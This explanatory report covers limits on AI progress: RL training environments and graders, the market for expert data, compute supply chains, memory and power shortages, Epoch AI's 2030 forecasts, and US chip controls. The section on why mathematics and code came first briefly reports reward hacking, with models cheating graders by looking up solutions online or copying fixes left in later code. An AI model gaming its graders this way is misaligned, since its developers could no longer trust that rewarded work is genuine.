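Reinforcement learning can give a model better examples than it usually produces, because an outside check identifies its best attempts. Developers run these attempts in an environment, which consists of the actions the model can take and the software it acts on. Barber and Denain describe environments that imitate a spreadsheet program, a holiday-rental website and a financial data terminal. Each task has an instruction and a grader, usually a program or another model, that scores the result.

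Suppose the task is to fix a bug and the grader runs tests on the repaired code. The model makes 64 attempts, of which 4 pass. A simple training method scores each pass as 1 and each failure as 0, then subtracts the average, which is 4/64 or about 0.06. The successful attempts end up with +0.94 and the failures with −0.06, so training reinforces the successful attempts. If all 64 attempts pass or all fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing.

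Tasks therefore have to match the model's ability. Several people told Barber and Denain that they want a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%. At 2%, a model has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, but at 0.1% the chance is only 6%. Once the model passes about 70% of the time, a developer might replace the task with a harder one. Tasks thus become less useful as models improve, whereas web text stays useful for training each new model. The successful attempts can still serve as training text for later models.

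Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates the compute cost of training on a task. If each attempt uses 500,000 tokens, 64 attempts at one task use 32 million. At $15 per million tokens, that costs $480, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five training runs. Mechanize sells environments and has an interest in showing that good tasks are worth their price. The $15 looks like a customer price, and a laboratory running its own model would probably pay less. Still, saving $200 on a task makes little sense if a faulty one wastes more than that in compute.

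Programming tasks are relatively easy to make in bulk. Kourabi and Patel describe a project that began with 450,000 proposed code changes from public repositories. It kept only changes that made at least one failing test pass and broke nothing else. After this and other filters, 21,336 tasks remained, less than 5% of the total. Another method puts bugs into working code, which gives a developer many more tasks from the same repository.

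### Why mathematics and code came first

Training with an unreliable grader can reinforce the wrong behavior. Suppose a model properly solves a hard task in 2% of its attempts and cheats successfully in another 2%. If the grader passes both, half of the rewarded attempts are cheats. Developers call this kind of cheating reward hacking. Models have looked up solutions online or found the correct repair in a later version of the code that the task's designers forgot to remove. Barber and Denain's interviewees most often named resistance to reward hacking as the mark of a good environment, and said that achieving it takes many rounds of testing.

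Mathematics and programming were the first subjects to benefit from this kind of training because both already had many tasks that a computer could check. Many mathematics problems need no environment. Running code also helps developers produce synthetic text, since they can use a model to translate a Python program into C++, run the result, and discard the versions that fail.

Most professional work has no such test. A legal brief can cite the right cases and still be unpersuasive, and its effect on a judge may not be known for months. *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* (Brown, 2026) discusses substitutes such as having another model judge the work or scoring it against a rubric, a written list of criteria. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of slide presentations, for which a data company might hire management consultants and designers to write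 the rubric. A model that trains against a rubric may learn to satisfy the criteria without doing the work well. Even in programming, some solutions that pass the same tests are much better designed than others.

The gap between checkable and uncheckable work would matter less if skills carried over from one to the other, but so far they seem to do so only partly. Chetan Rane, who leads work on agents and environments at the data company Scale AI, told Kantrowitz that some generalisation happens but has "fundamental limitations" (*Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, 2026). One founder of a company that builds training environments said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities.

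Models have nevertheless improved at work that is hard to check. OpenAI's GDPval test covers tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a tax return or a presentation for a client, and experts compare the model's work with a professional's. By January 2026, they judged GPT-5.2's work at least as good as the professional's 71% of the time, according to Kourabi and Patel. The test favours well-specified digital tasks, so it probably overstates how well models would do the full job.

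### Work bought from experts

When software can't grade an AI model's work, developers pay people to write tasks, example answers and rubrics. The largest suppliers now resemble staffing agencies. Mercor began as a recruitment company, and its chief executive, Brendan Foody, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that its network has more than five million experts. Mercor raised $750 million in November at a valuation of $20 billion.

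Far fewer people work for Mercor at any one time. Minfin's *Mercor pays experts in various fields more than $1 million a day* (2026) reports that the company was paying more than $1.5 million a day to over 30,000 contractors, at rates of up to $100 an hour. That averages about $50 per person per day, so most were probably working only a few hours a week. ifeng's *The AI "data factory" behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from foundation model developers, and that it pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors.

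This data can't become cheaper as quickly as rewritten text, because most of the money goes to skilled people for their time. It is also hard to produce more of it without losing quality. People in the industry told Barber and Denain that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking that they haven't used a language model to do the work.

However, once an expert has written a task, a supplier can sell it to any number of laboratories. An exclusive contract costs four to five times as much as a shared one. The six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), although this figure includes data services other than environments.

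### Company records and records of use

Companies produce a great deal of data as a by-product of their work. A private code repository contains years of bugs and their fixes, which a data company can turn into programming tasks. Kourabi and Patel believe that some buyers have acquired failed start-ups just for their code. Other kinds of private records are for sale too. In *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data*, Scale AI advertises environments built with real enterprise data, in which a model has to complete whole tasks inside a realistic company.

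Copying the software that a company uses is cheaper. A replica of a simple website costs around $20,000, and one of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many of these replicas are buggy and useless. Even a perfect replica doesn't show how a particular company works. Foody points out that an AI agent needs to know both how people generally do a task and how a particular company does it, with its own systems, policies and standards. Records from one firm may therefore be of limited help at another.

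Developers with popular products can also learn from their users. Cursor and Windsurf, which make programming software, have used selected user data to train competitive models, despite having far less money than the leading laboratories. Google can see how hundreds of millions of people use its documents and spreadsheets, though Kourabi and Patel expect internal politics to slow its use of this data. Such data costs little to collect once a product has many users, but it is an imperfect guide to quality, because a programmer may accept a suggested line of code that looks right but is wrong.

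### DePue's case that data is the binding constraint

Will DePue argues in *A Stargate for Data* (2026) that a shortage of data has become a new limit on AI. He calls the internet a one-time subsidy, because people spent decades writing and uploading text for other reasons and developers then got it almost free. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code drew on another supply of free material, and he thinks hard tasks of this kind are also running short. He believes existing methods could automate most knowledge work if developers had the right data for every job, including its software, procedures and unusual cases.

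Much of that information was never written down. For example, an experienced claims handler may know which documents to doubt without having recorded the reasons. DePue argues that a more efficient algorithm cannot learn from information that nobody has collected. He also thinks that data becomes more valuable as models improve, because handling the last 1% of a job can be what allows a company to automate all of it.

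He puts spending on outside data suppliers at roughly $7 billion a year and expects total data spending to pass $100 billion a year by 2030. He gives no source for the $7 billion, but it is plausible, since Mercor's revenue alone was running at $2 billion a year by June 2026. The forecast is bolder because it requires spending to nearly double every year, whereas Mercor's first-half revenue rose 70% from the year before. If the whole industry grew at that rate, spending would reach about $58 billion in 2030.

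Briefly's *A star OpenAI engineer says he's starting a new team* reports that DePue has returned to OpenAI, which Kourabi and Patel believe spends more on data than its rivals do. His job gives him a close view of what laboratories lack, but his employer would benefit if governments and businesses treated data collection as a national project, as he proposes.

Spending so far only partly supports his argument. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). That is more than DePue thinks the whole industry pays data suppliers in a year. If another dollar of data were worth much more than another dollar of compute, laboratories would have good reason to move money from compute to data.

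Developers may be unable to get more data quickly, because suppliers struggle to produce more of the same quality. In that case data could be what limits progress, even though it takes a small part of the budget. But compute is short too. According to Anthropic's filing, customers have consistently wanted more than the company had the compute to provide. DePue's claim is more convincing for particular occupations than for AI as a whole. He says models would be as good at accounting as they are at programming if they had as much training data for it. This is reasonable, but nobody has yet collected enough accounting data to find out.

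### Could models manage without this data?

One reply to DePue is that models could come to need less data. A reader of his essay points out that a fruit fly learns to avoid a smell after a single shock, so today's models may need so much data because of how they are designed. The experiments with repeated and rewritten text show that models can learn more from the same material, but the largest gains come from small models and small datasets. The experiments also concern text that already exists, so they don't show how a model could learn the claims handler's unrecorded reasons.

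Models could gain that kind of knowledge by learning on the job. Another reader expects companies to refuse to sell records that give them an advantage, and suggests models that learn inside a company without sending anything back to the laboratory. The closest existing services train a model on a customer's own tasks. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel judged OpenAI's version unstable and too expensive for most customers. Start-ups offered similar training for about a fifth of the price, often at a loss. These services train a model in separate runs, so they are weak evidence that a model could keep learning from its daily work as a new employee does.

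The evidence for simulation is stronger, at least where people know the rules of what they want to simulate. Models already learn from simulated copies of software. In robotics, *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) describes a project that turned about 1,900 hours of first-person video into more than 18,000 hours of training data for robots.

Simulation is much less reliable for living cells, because biologists don't understand cells well enough to write down all the rules. Developers have to run real experiments instead, which can each cost hundreds or thousands of dollars and take hours or days. A model might make 64 attempts at one programming task, and the same number of experiments at $500 each would cost $32,000. Periodic Labs, a company that wants to train an AI scientist, plans to test ideas in increasingly accurate simulators first, then test only the promising ones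 in its physical laboratory.

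## What limits the supply of computing power?

Several ways of coping with scarce data, such as having a model attempt each task many times, need less material from people but more chip time. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, while the compute used to train leading language models was growing fivefold. Training compute can grow faster than chip sales for a while because laboratories can take a larger share of the world's AI chips, and AI chipmakers can outbid phone and PC makers for memory and factory time. When little is left to take from other users, computing power for AI can grow only as fast as companies build new factories, power stations and data centres.

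### From chip factory to data centre

Supplying computing power takes several steps, and a shortage at any of them holds up the rest. Lithography machines first print the circuits of AI chips on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. In a later step called advanced packaging, a factory mounts the finished processors next to stacks of fast memory. Server makers then assemble the packaged chips into racks, and a data centre operator connects the racks to power, cooling and a network.

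| Step | Time needed to add capacity | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | About two years or more | Large expansion under way, with demand still ahead of it |
| Advanced packaging | About a year to double, at the pace of 2024 | Short |
| High-bandwidth memory | About two years for a new factory | Short until at least the end of 2027 |
| Transformers | Two to three years | Short |
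| Gas turbines | About five years | Short |
| Grid connections | Five to ten years in many places | Long queues |
| Transmission lines | About ten years | A main cause of grid delays |
| Gigawatt data centre | About two years | Many under construction |

In a 2024 analysis of how far AI training could grow, Epoch AI found that printing chip circuits was not the main difficulty. The two million H100 chips that Nvidia was expected to ship that year would use only about 5% of the capacity of TSMC's 5-nanometre production lines. AI companies could therefore get many more processors by outbidding other customers, such as Apple, which had taken about 90% of TSMC's 3-nanometre production in 2023. But Epoch AI expected the output of TSMC's most advanced wafers to grow by only 5% to 20% a year, so this would not work indefinitely.

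TSMC has announced it will spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* Chipmakers still expand cautiously. Lennart Heim, a policy researcher who co-founded Epoch AI, says in the article that TSMC would go bankrupt if it built a factory without a customer and could not keep it 80% busy. A laboratory may want a hundred times more chips today, but TSMC has to judge whether anyone will want them when the factory opens.

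Packaging was a tighter limit in 2024. TSMC's main packaging process for AI chips handled about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023, and the company planned to reach about 34,000 a month by the end of 2024. Capacity expanded further, but the International Energy Agency (IEA) still included packaging in its list of shortages in November 2026.

### The memory shortage

AI processors use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked chips of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers. A gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. When a memory maker moves a wafer to AI, the market for phones and PCs therefore loses about three gigabytes for every gigabyte that AI gains. Each new generation of AI hardware also uses more high-bandwidth memory.

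The market research firm IDC (2025) called this a potentially permanent reallocation of the world's wafer capacity. By August 2026, IDC (2026) estimated that the costs of DRAM and of NAND, the memory used for storage, had each risen more than 300% in a year. Mediasat's *IDC* (2026) reports on the firm's December forecast, in which long contracts and AI orders tie up about half of memory makers' available capacity. IDC expects no relief before the second half of 2028. Makers will open new production lines that year, but they will probably supply customers buying memory for AI and other servers first, because those customers are more profitable.

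So far, the memory shortage has affected phone buyers heavily. IDC expects shipments to fall from 1.27 billion phones in 2025 to 953 million in 2027, while the average price rises to $682. AI companies can more easily afford higher memory prices, but production still limits how much they can buy. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last at least until the end of 2027. Analysts estimate that production until then can support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year.

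### Power and construction

A gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI, but the grid may need much longer to supply it with power. In its November 2026 outlook, the IEA found that planned data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can support at their peak. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* quotes the agency's warning that developers will not build all of them. In Texas, large users had requested more than 230 gigawatts of connections by January 2026, while the state's record demand is 85 gigawatts. Speculative requests like these lengthen the wait for everyone, because the grid operator has to study them as well as the serious ones.

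Building a power station is often quicker than connecting it to the grid. A renewable plant takes one to five years to build, and transmission works can take three to five times longer, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. Some developers avoid the wait by generating power from gas on site. But turbines are also in short supply, and IEA analysis shows that, to be reliable, a site with no other source of power needs generating capacity 30% to 70% above its demand. The agency expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030.

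The cost of power is a smaller obstacle. In 2024, an H100 cost about $30,000 and needed 1.7 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI calculated that building and running gas plants to power it would add about $6,000, or 20%, even with carbon capture. It expected power to cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030, because computing power per dollar was growing faster than computing power per watt. Developers could afford that, but paying more does little to shorten a ten-year wait for a transmission line.

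Construction has nevertheless been very fast. The IEA tracks 93 purpose-built AI data centres by satellite, and their combined capacity grew from under 2 gigawatts to 17 gigawatts in the two years to September 2026. Once complete, they should reach about 50 gigawatts. The agency expects the world's total data centre capacity to grow from 120 gigawatts to about 240 gigawatts by 2030.

### How Epoch AI estimated what was feasible by 2030

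Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Such a run would use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's and would continue the growth Epoch had measured, about fourfold a year. Epoch based this conclusion on estimates of the largest run that each of four limits would allow.

| Limit | Supply available by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
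| Power | 2 to 45 gigawatts for one developer, across several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents for one run | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, including images and video | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Up to nine months of training | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI based its power estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train on 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts per chip, the training run needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, lower-precision arithmetic to double that efficiency, and training runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the larger run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's,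 or nearly 6 gigawatts.

To see whether one developer could get that much, the researchers projected that the power capacity of American data centres would grow 15% a year, from 40 gigawatts to about 90. Other uses would take 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. A company that had a third of this and put 80% of its share into one training run would use 8 gigawatts for it.

No single site was likely to supply that much power, so the developer would have to train across several. Sites that train one model together must exchange updates after every batch, the group of tokens that the model processes before the software adjusts its parameters. The signal delay around an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre is only about 110 milliseconds per update, but sending the data takes longer. With one of the best network switches of 2024 at each site, exchanging updates for a model of 16 trillion parameters would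 take about five seconds, which would limit a 300-day run to 3 × 10^28 FLOP. But developers can install many switches and lay more fibre, and Epoch AI judged that this would be much easier than finding the power.

A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need computing power equal to almost 20 million H100 chips. If a laboratory could get a fifth of production, the world would have to make the equivalent of about 100 million H100s. Based on plans for packaging and memory, the researchers projected that AI chip production would grow 30% to 100% a year. They also factored in a 44% yearly gain in the speed of each chip. Their median estimate was that chip supply would allow a run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP.

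The data estimate includes images and video as well as web text. The internet holds roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens for each image or second, these add about 400 trillion tokens, nearly as much as the text. The range for data is so wide because the 22 is a rough guess from a range of 2 to 290, and because nobody knows how much a model learns about subjects like law or programming from unrelated video.

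### The latency limit

Adding chips can't shorten a training run indefinitely, because some of the work has to happen in order. Each layer of a model needs the previous layer's result. During training, the software runs each batch forward through all the layers and then back, and it must adjust the parameters before starting the next batch.

On 2024 hardware, each large multiplication within a layer took at least 13.7 microseconds, of which 4.5 were spent on the calculation and 9.2 on sharing the result among the chips in a server. A layer needs about four of these multiplications in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, so it takes at least 110 microseconds per batch. Epoch AI rounded this up to 120.

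Suppose a developer has nine months, or about 24 million seconds, to train a model with 700 trillion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, it needs 1.4 × 10^16 tokens. Batches of 60 million tokens, the size reportedly used to train GPT-4, would divide these into 233 million batches, leaving a tenth of a second for each. At 120 microseconds per layer, that is enough for about 850 layers. Epoch AI assumed that the number of layers grows with the cube root of model size, and found that 700 trillion parameters was about the largest model that would fit in the time. Training it would take 6 × 10^31 FLOP.

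Beyond that point, doubling a model's parameters raises its minimum training time about 2.5-fold, because the model needs twice as many batches and about 1.26 times as many layers. Spreading the multiplications over many servers also adds delay, which lowered the largest possible training run to about 7 × 10^30 FLOP in one calculation.

Larger batches would help, because the model would need fewer of them. But each batch is used only to estimate how to adjust the parameters, and beyond a certain size, extra tokens do little to improve that estimate. If that size grows with the model, as some researchers suspect, the latency limit is higher. Even the low end of Epoch AI's final range for this limit is 15 times the size of the training run it thought feasible by 2030, so latency is unlikely to limit training before power or chips do.

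### What has happened since

Chip supply has grown faster than the 2030 forecast required. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold each year, the total will pass 100 million in the second half of 2027. Power for AI is also growing quickly. The 2024 analysis projected that US AI data centres would have about 30 gigawatts by 2030, and the 93 sites that the IEA tracks worldwide already had 17 gigawatts in 2026.

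Epoch AI had expected power to become the tightest limit, followed by chips. Grid delays did become serious, but memory prices have risen most sharply, and Epoch AI had named memory as one of the two main limits on chipmaking. It is hard to say whether the shortage of power or of memory now holds AI back more. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in early 2026, which shows that working chips are scarce, but either shortage could have caused the rise.

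Less evidence is available about the training runs themselves. If the largest run had grown fourfold a year from about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in mid-2024, it would have reached roughly 10^27 FLOP by late 2026. Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025, and GPT-5's pretraining used less compute than the trend predicted. A developer that started from 10^27 FLOP and increased its compute fivefold a year would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in early 2030. The forecast therefore still looks physically possible, but Epoch AI did not claim that companies would choose to spend so much on one run.

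### How long training can outgrow supply

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, projects that the world's installed AI computing power will grow 2.3-fold a year and the compute for the largest training runs will grow four- to fivefold. It estimates that a frontier training run uses about 2.5% of installed capacity while it lasts, so both rates could continue for some time. At these rates, the share would roughly double each year and reach 26% after three to four years. The 26% figure is Epoch AI's central estimate from 2024 of the share that one developer could put into a single run.

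The same chips perform twice as many operations in six months as in three, so developers can partly make up for a limited supply of chips with longer training runs. But few would want a run to last more than a year, because by the end they would be training with outdated methods.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to other language models, image and video generation, and recommender systems such as the one that orders an Instagram feed. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025, while the world's total grew about threefold in 2025. If two companies with 20% of the world's compute kept growing at fourfold a year while the total grew threefold, their share would rise by a third each year, reaching about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after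 five.

AI laboratories would have to pay enough to draw chips away from Google's cloud customers and Meta's advertising business long before they had all the chips. Once they had them all, their compute could keep growing fourfold a year only if the whole industry's did. Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop if this growth slows, since developers can keep training new models with a fixed amount of compute, but it regards the growth in compute as the main physical trend behind progress at the frontier.

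### Training, experiments and users

A laboratory's own projects also compete for chips. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI assumed that a developer could use 80% of its compute for training. It reasoned that serving a model takes about as much compute as training it. If each year's model takes four times as much compute to train as the last, the developer needs four units to train the new model for every unit it uses to serve the old one.

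This leaves little room for experiments, which take most of the research compute. Heim told Scientific American that, according to recent reports, something like 60% of compute goes to research and development and the rest to users. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If both figures applied to one company, its final runs would take about 6% of its compute over a year. The company could use far more for a few months, but most of its researchers would have to stop testing ideas, including some that might make the next run cheaper. The largest runs are therefore likely to stay well below the size that the supply of chips would allow.

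A laboratory can't neglect serving users either, because that brings in the money for everything else. In March 2026, some heavy users of Anthropic's Claude used up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes. Anthropic had made sessions at busy times count for more toward users' limits, and it stopped some outside tools from using flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began closing its video service Sora as the number of developers using its programming assistant Codex each week rose to four million.

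Heim explains that flat monthly prices suit most internet services because a heavy user costs them little more than a light one. With AI, someone who uses a model ten times as much costs the company about ten times as much. The company can raise prices, limit use, or send easy questions to a smaller model. Heim thinks companies have preferred limits so far because limits let everybody keep some access. User demand follows the working day, but training runs around the clock, so a laboratory with enough capacity for busy hours can use some of it for research at night.

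### Why memory limits the writing of tokens

Even fast processors may sit idle while a model writes, because reading the model's parameters from memory can take longer than the arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) considers Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters that uses 32 billion of them for each token. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can perform 7.2 × 10^17 low-precision operations a second and read 576 terabytes a second from its memory. One token needs about 6.4 × 10^10 operations, which take the rack less than a tenth of a microsecond. Reading the 32 billion parameters, which take up 16 gigabytes at half a byte each, takes 28 microseconds, about 300 times as long.

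Operators reduce this waste by serving many people at once. Different tokens use different parts of the model, so with hundreds of users the rack has to read nearly all the parameters at every step. That read takes about 0.87 milliseconds and serves all the users.

Batching does not help with the data that the model stores about each conversation, because users cannot share it. A conversation of 8,500 tokens requires about 280 megabytes of this data, and the chips reread all of it for every new token. A programming session of 128,000 tokens requires about 15 times as much, so long tasks for AI agents are especially demanding on memory.

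Arithmetic, rather than memory, usually limits how fast a model reads a prompt. The model has all the prompt's tokens from the start and can process them together, so it does thousands of calculations with each parameter it reads. Many operators schedule this work for when the processors would otherwise wait for memory. They also have a small model guess several tokens ahead, and the large model checks the guesses in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this guessing raises total output by 1.6 to 2 times.

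Reinforcement learning also depends on memory, because the model learns from its own attempts, which are mostly text it has written. A memory shortage therefore affects training as well as chatbots.

### Is demand growing faster than supply?

Epoch AI estimated how much text the world's chips could produce by assuming that all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 were running Kimi K2.6 and delivering at least 35 tokens per second to each user. It calculated how long the chips would spend on arithmetic and on reading memory, then compared its formula with 111 real tests. The chips achieved about 65% of their top arithmetic speed and 30% of their top memory speed. After Epoch AI adjusted for these lower speeds, the estimated total output depended heavily on prompt length.

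| Prompt length | Output of all the chips, in tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

These chips make up only about 40% of the world's AI computing power, so the true capacity could be higher. It could also be lower, because laboratories use many of the chips for research and some leading models probably need more computing power to run than Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI found that the chips' total arithmetic speed was growing 3.4-fold a year and their memory speed 4.1-fold. The slower of the two limits capacity in the long run, so Epoch projected that capacity would grow 3.4-fold a year. If chip sales keep growing only 2.5-fold a year, as its November figures indicate, capacity will eventually grow more slowly than that.

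Demand is harder to measure. The number of tokens Google processes and an outside estimate of the total for all providers had each grown about tenfold in a year. Epoch AI also estimated what demand would be if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as some engineers at Meta and Apple. About 47% of the roughly 30 million software engineers used AI daily in mid-2025. At one million to 25 million output tokens a day each, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second.

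When demand overtakes supply depends on which of these numbers is right. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, capacity is 6 billion tokens per second. If both growth rates hold, demand exceeds capacity in less than five months if it starts at 4 billion, but only after more than three years if it starts at 200 million. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, the higher estimate of demand is already eight times capacity.

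The tenfold growth should also be read with caution. Token counts combine large and small models, and a growing share may come from small ones that need far less compute. Prices have also changed, and people use more of a service when it gets cheaper. Still, the usage limits and rising rental prices of 2026 are independent signs of a shortage. Epoch AI expects companies to reserve the largest models for work that justifies a high price, such as programming. It expects most people to use smaller models that soon match today's best.

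### Money

The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expects that spending to rise a further 75% in 2026. The companies cannot fund this much from their own balance sheets, so the pace of construction increasingly depends on lenders and investors. Epoch AI expected all AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output.

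Rapid revenue growth is the best argument that this spending can continue. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and reportedly approached $45 billion by May. It agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent one of xAI's Memphis data centres and part of another. OpenAI's president testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its spending the year before. Commitments like these give suppliers a reason to build, but the laboratories may end up paying for idle chips if demand falls short. Some investors already seem worried. Asianet Newsable reports that a fund invested in companies that rent out AI infrastructure had fallen more than 43% in 2026, even as the IEA forecast another $4 trillion of investment related to data centres by 2030.

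How fast spending has to rise depends on how quickly chips improve. According to Epoch AI, the computing performance a dollar buys has grown 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, increasing compute 2.5-fold each year requires spending to grow about 68% a year, close to the recent growth in the largest companies' capital spending. Starting from $1 trillion, spending would reach about $4.7 trillion after three years. Fourfold growth in compute would require spending to multiply by about 2.7 each year, reaching $19 trillion after three years. That is about a sixth of the world's current output, and only an economy that AI had already transformed could afford it.

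Epoch AI noted in 2024 that workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so investors could reasonably spend trillions on AI that might do even part of that work. This argument depends on confidence in future models. Investors pay for larger clusters because they expect better models, and forecasters base the same expectation partly on that spending. A disappointing generation of models, slow adoption by customers or higher interest rates could weaken confidence well before the industry ran out of power or memory.

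Compute would keep growing for some time even if spending stopped rising. If sales grew 2.5-fold in 2026, the world would have about 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year, including 33 million sold that year. If spending then stayed flat and chips still improved by 49% a year, the total would grow about 1.9-fold in 2027 and 1.7-fold in 2028, before subtracting retired chips. Expensive memory could make the improvement smaller, because a laboratory could buy fewer chips with the same budget.

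## What happens when developers are cut off from chips or data?

If compute or data limits AI progress, developers with less of it should fall behind those with more. Chinese companies have worked under US chip controls since 2022. Universities and small companies can't afford large clusters, and people who build robots or work on rarely written languages have little data to train on. These groups also differ from the leading American laboratories in money and staff. None of them has lost access completely, so their results are evidence about partial shortages but a poor guide to complete ones.

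### US chip controls

The United States has revised its chip export rules many times, sometimes to close a gap and sometimes to allow more sales. Malay Mail's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2025) and Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* describe most of the changes.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Exporters need a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China |
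| October 2023 | The rules extend to chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the limits |
| December 2024 | The US bans sales of high-bandwidth memory to China |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration drops a planned worldwide licence rule, so Chinese companies can keep renting chips abroad |
| January 2026 | Officials begin to consider exports of Nvidia's H200, a chip about 18 months behind the best, case by case |
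| November 2026 | Overseas data centres need a licence to supply Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s provide |

When a Chinese laboratory lacks Nvidia chips, its own government may be part of the reason, as well as these rules. The US approved exports of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. But Beijing wants companies to buy Chinese chips, and it told some of them that it would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions*. In August, TrendForce (2026) still considered deliveries highly uncertain.

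### The compute behind DeepSeek's models

Many people concluded that the controls had failed when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable chatbot in January 2025. Its underlying model, V3, used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training required about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek reported that training took 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour. The figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

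V3 was also a weak test of the controls. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rules. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Lennart Heim called such chips just as effective as the restricted ones. DeepSeek had reportedly also acquired 20,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips before the rules tightened. Heim expected the controls to have little immediate effect on models that needed around 20,000 chips, but more once a training run needed millions.

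Later models are more informative. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, from April 2026, took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain, three times as much as V3 sixteen months earlier. Pretraining compute thus grew about 2.3-fold a year, less than half the long-run rate for leading models. Two models don't establish a trend, and DeepSeek may have wanted to save money. Still, one would expect slow growth from a company that could get only a small part of the Huawei chips it wanted.

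DeepSeek's methods have meanwhile kept improving. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) presents a model that, after initial training alone, performed about as well as V4-Pro in DeepSeek's internal tests, with far fewer active parameters. The paper attributes part of the gain to better selection of training data.

### How far behind are Chinese and open-weight models?

American companies have made every frontier model since 2023, according to Epoch AI's index of capabilities. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Most of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters, so the lag of open-weight models is a rough guide to China's. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the best open-weight models four months behind the best closed ones, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The open-weight lag had grown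 slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

Epoch AI's newest figure, from October 2026, covers only cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

The estimated lag depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. The longer estimate is probably more accurate, because developers can train towards public questions, even by accident. CAISI, a US government testing centre, tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro itself and estimated that it was about eight months behind. It judged the model close to GPT-5, while DeepSeek had compared it with the newer GPT-5.4. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI found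 a widening gap, while the independent Artificial Analysis index showed a fairly steady one.

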